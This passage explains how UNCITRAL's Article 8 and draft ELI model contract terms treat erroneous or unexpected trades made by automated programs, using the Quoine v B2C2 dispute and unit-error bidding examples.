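UNCITRAL (2025) explains in its guide to the law that this covers programming errors, transmission errors, outside interference, and surprising actions by a system that is working as designed. It does not cover a person's typing mistakes, which another UN convention addresses. Article 8 is optional for countries that adopt the law, and parties can agree on different terms. It also leaves in place trading platforms' rules for reversing erroneous trades.

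The second condition protects certainty by allowing an escape only when the other party had reason to suspect a problem. In the first-price version of the unit-error example, the seller receives 1,000 for an item that normally sells for about 150, so it should probably have known. In the second-price version, the faulty bidder pays 150. If the seller sees only that price, it has no reason to suspect a problem and can keep the money.

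Article 8 might have helped Quoine in its dispute with B2C2, since a price 250 times the market rate is a strong sign of an error. But nobody at B2C2 was watching when the programs traded. UNCITRAL considered a rule for determining a person's state of mind when a program acts alone, but left the question to judges. Quoine would also have had to show that it could not reasonably have expected such trades, even though it had forgotten to update its own software.

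Businesses can settle some of these questions in advance by contract. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026), a working draft that the European Law Institute has not adopted, offers several definitions of an "unexpected outcome". One covers any action that departs from the limits or goals the user set. This would include a faulty currency conversion, but not a purchase made because the user typed in the wrong maximum price, since the program would have obeyed its settings. The user would have to pay for that purchase.

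The draft also offers alternative rules for unexpected outcomes. In one version, the user is not bound by such an outcome, whether or not the other party could have noticed the problem. This protects the owner of a faulty agent better than Article 8 does, but it makes every deal with that agent less certain. In another version, the user is bound unless it objects promptly. The user can still wait briefly to see whether the mistake turns out to be profitable, so the contract should replace "promptly" with a fixed deadline, which should be short if prices move quickly.
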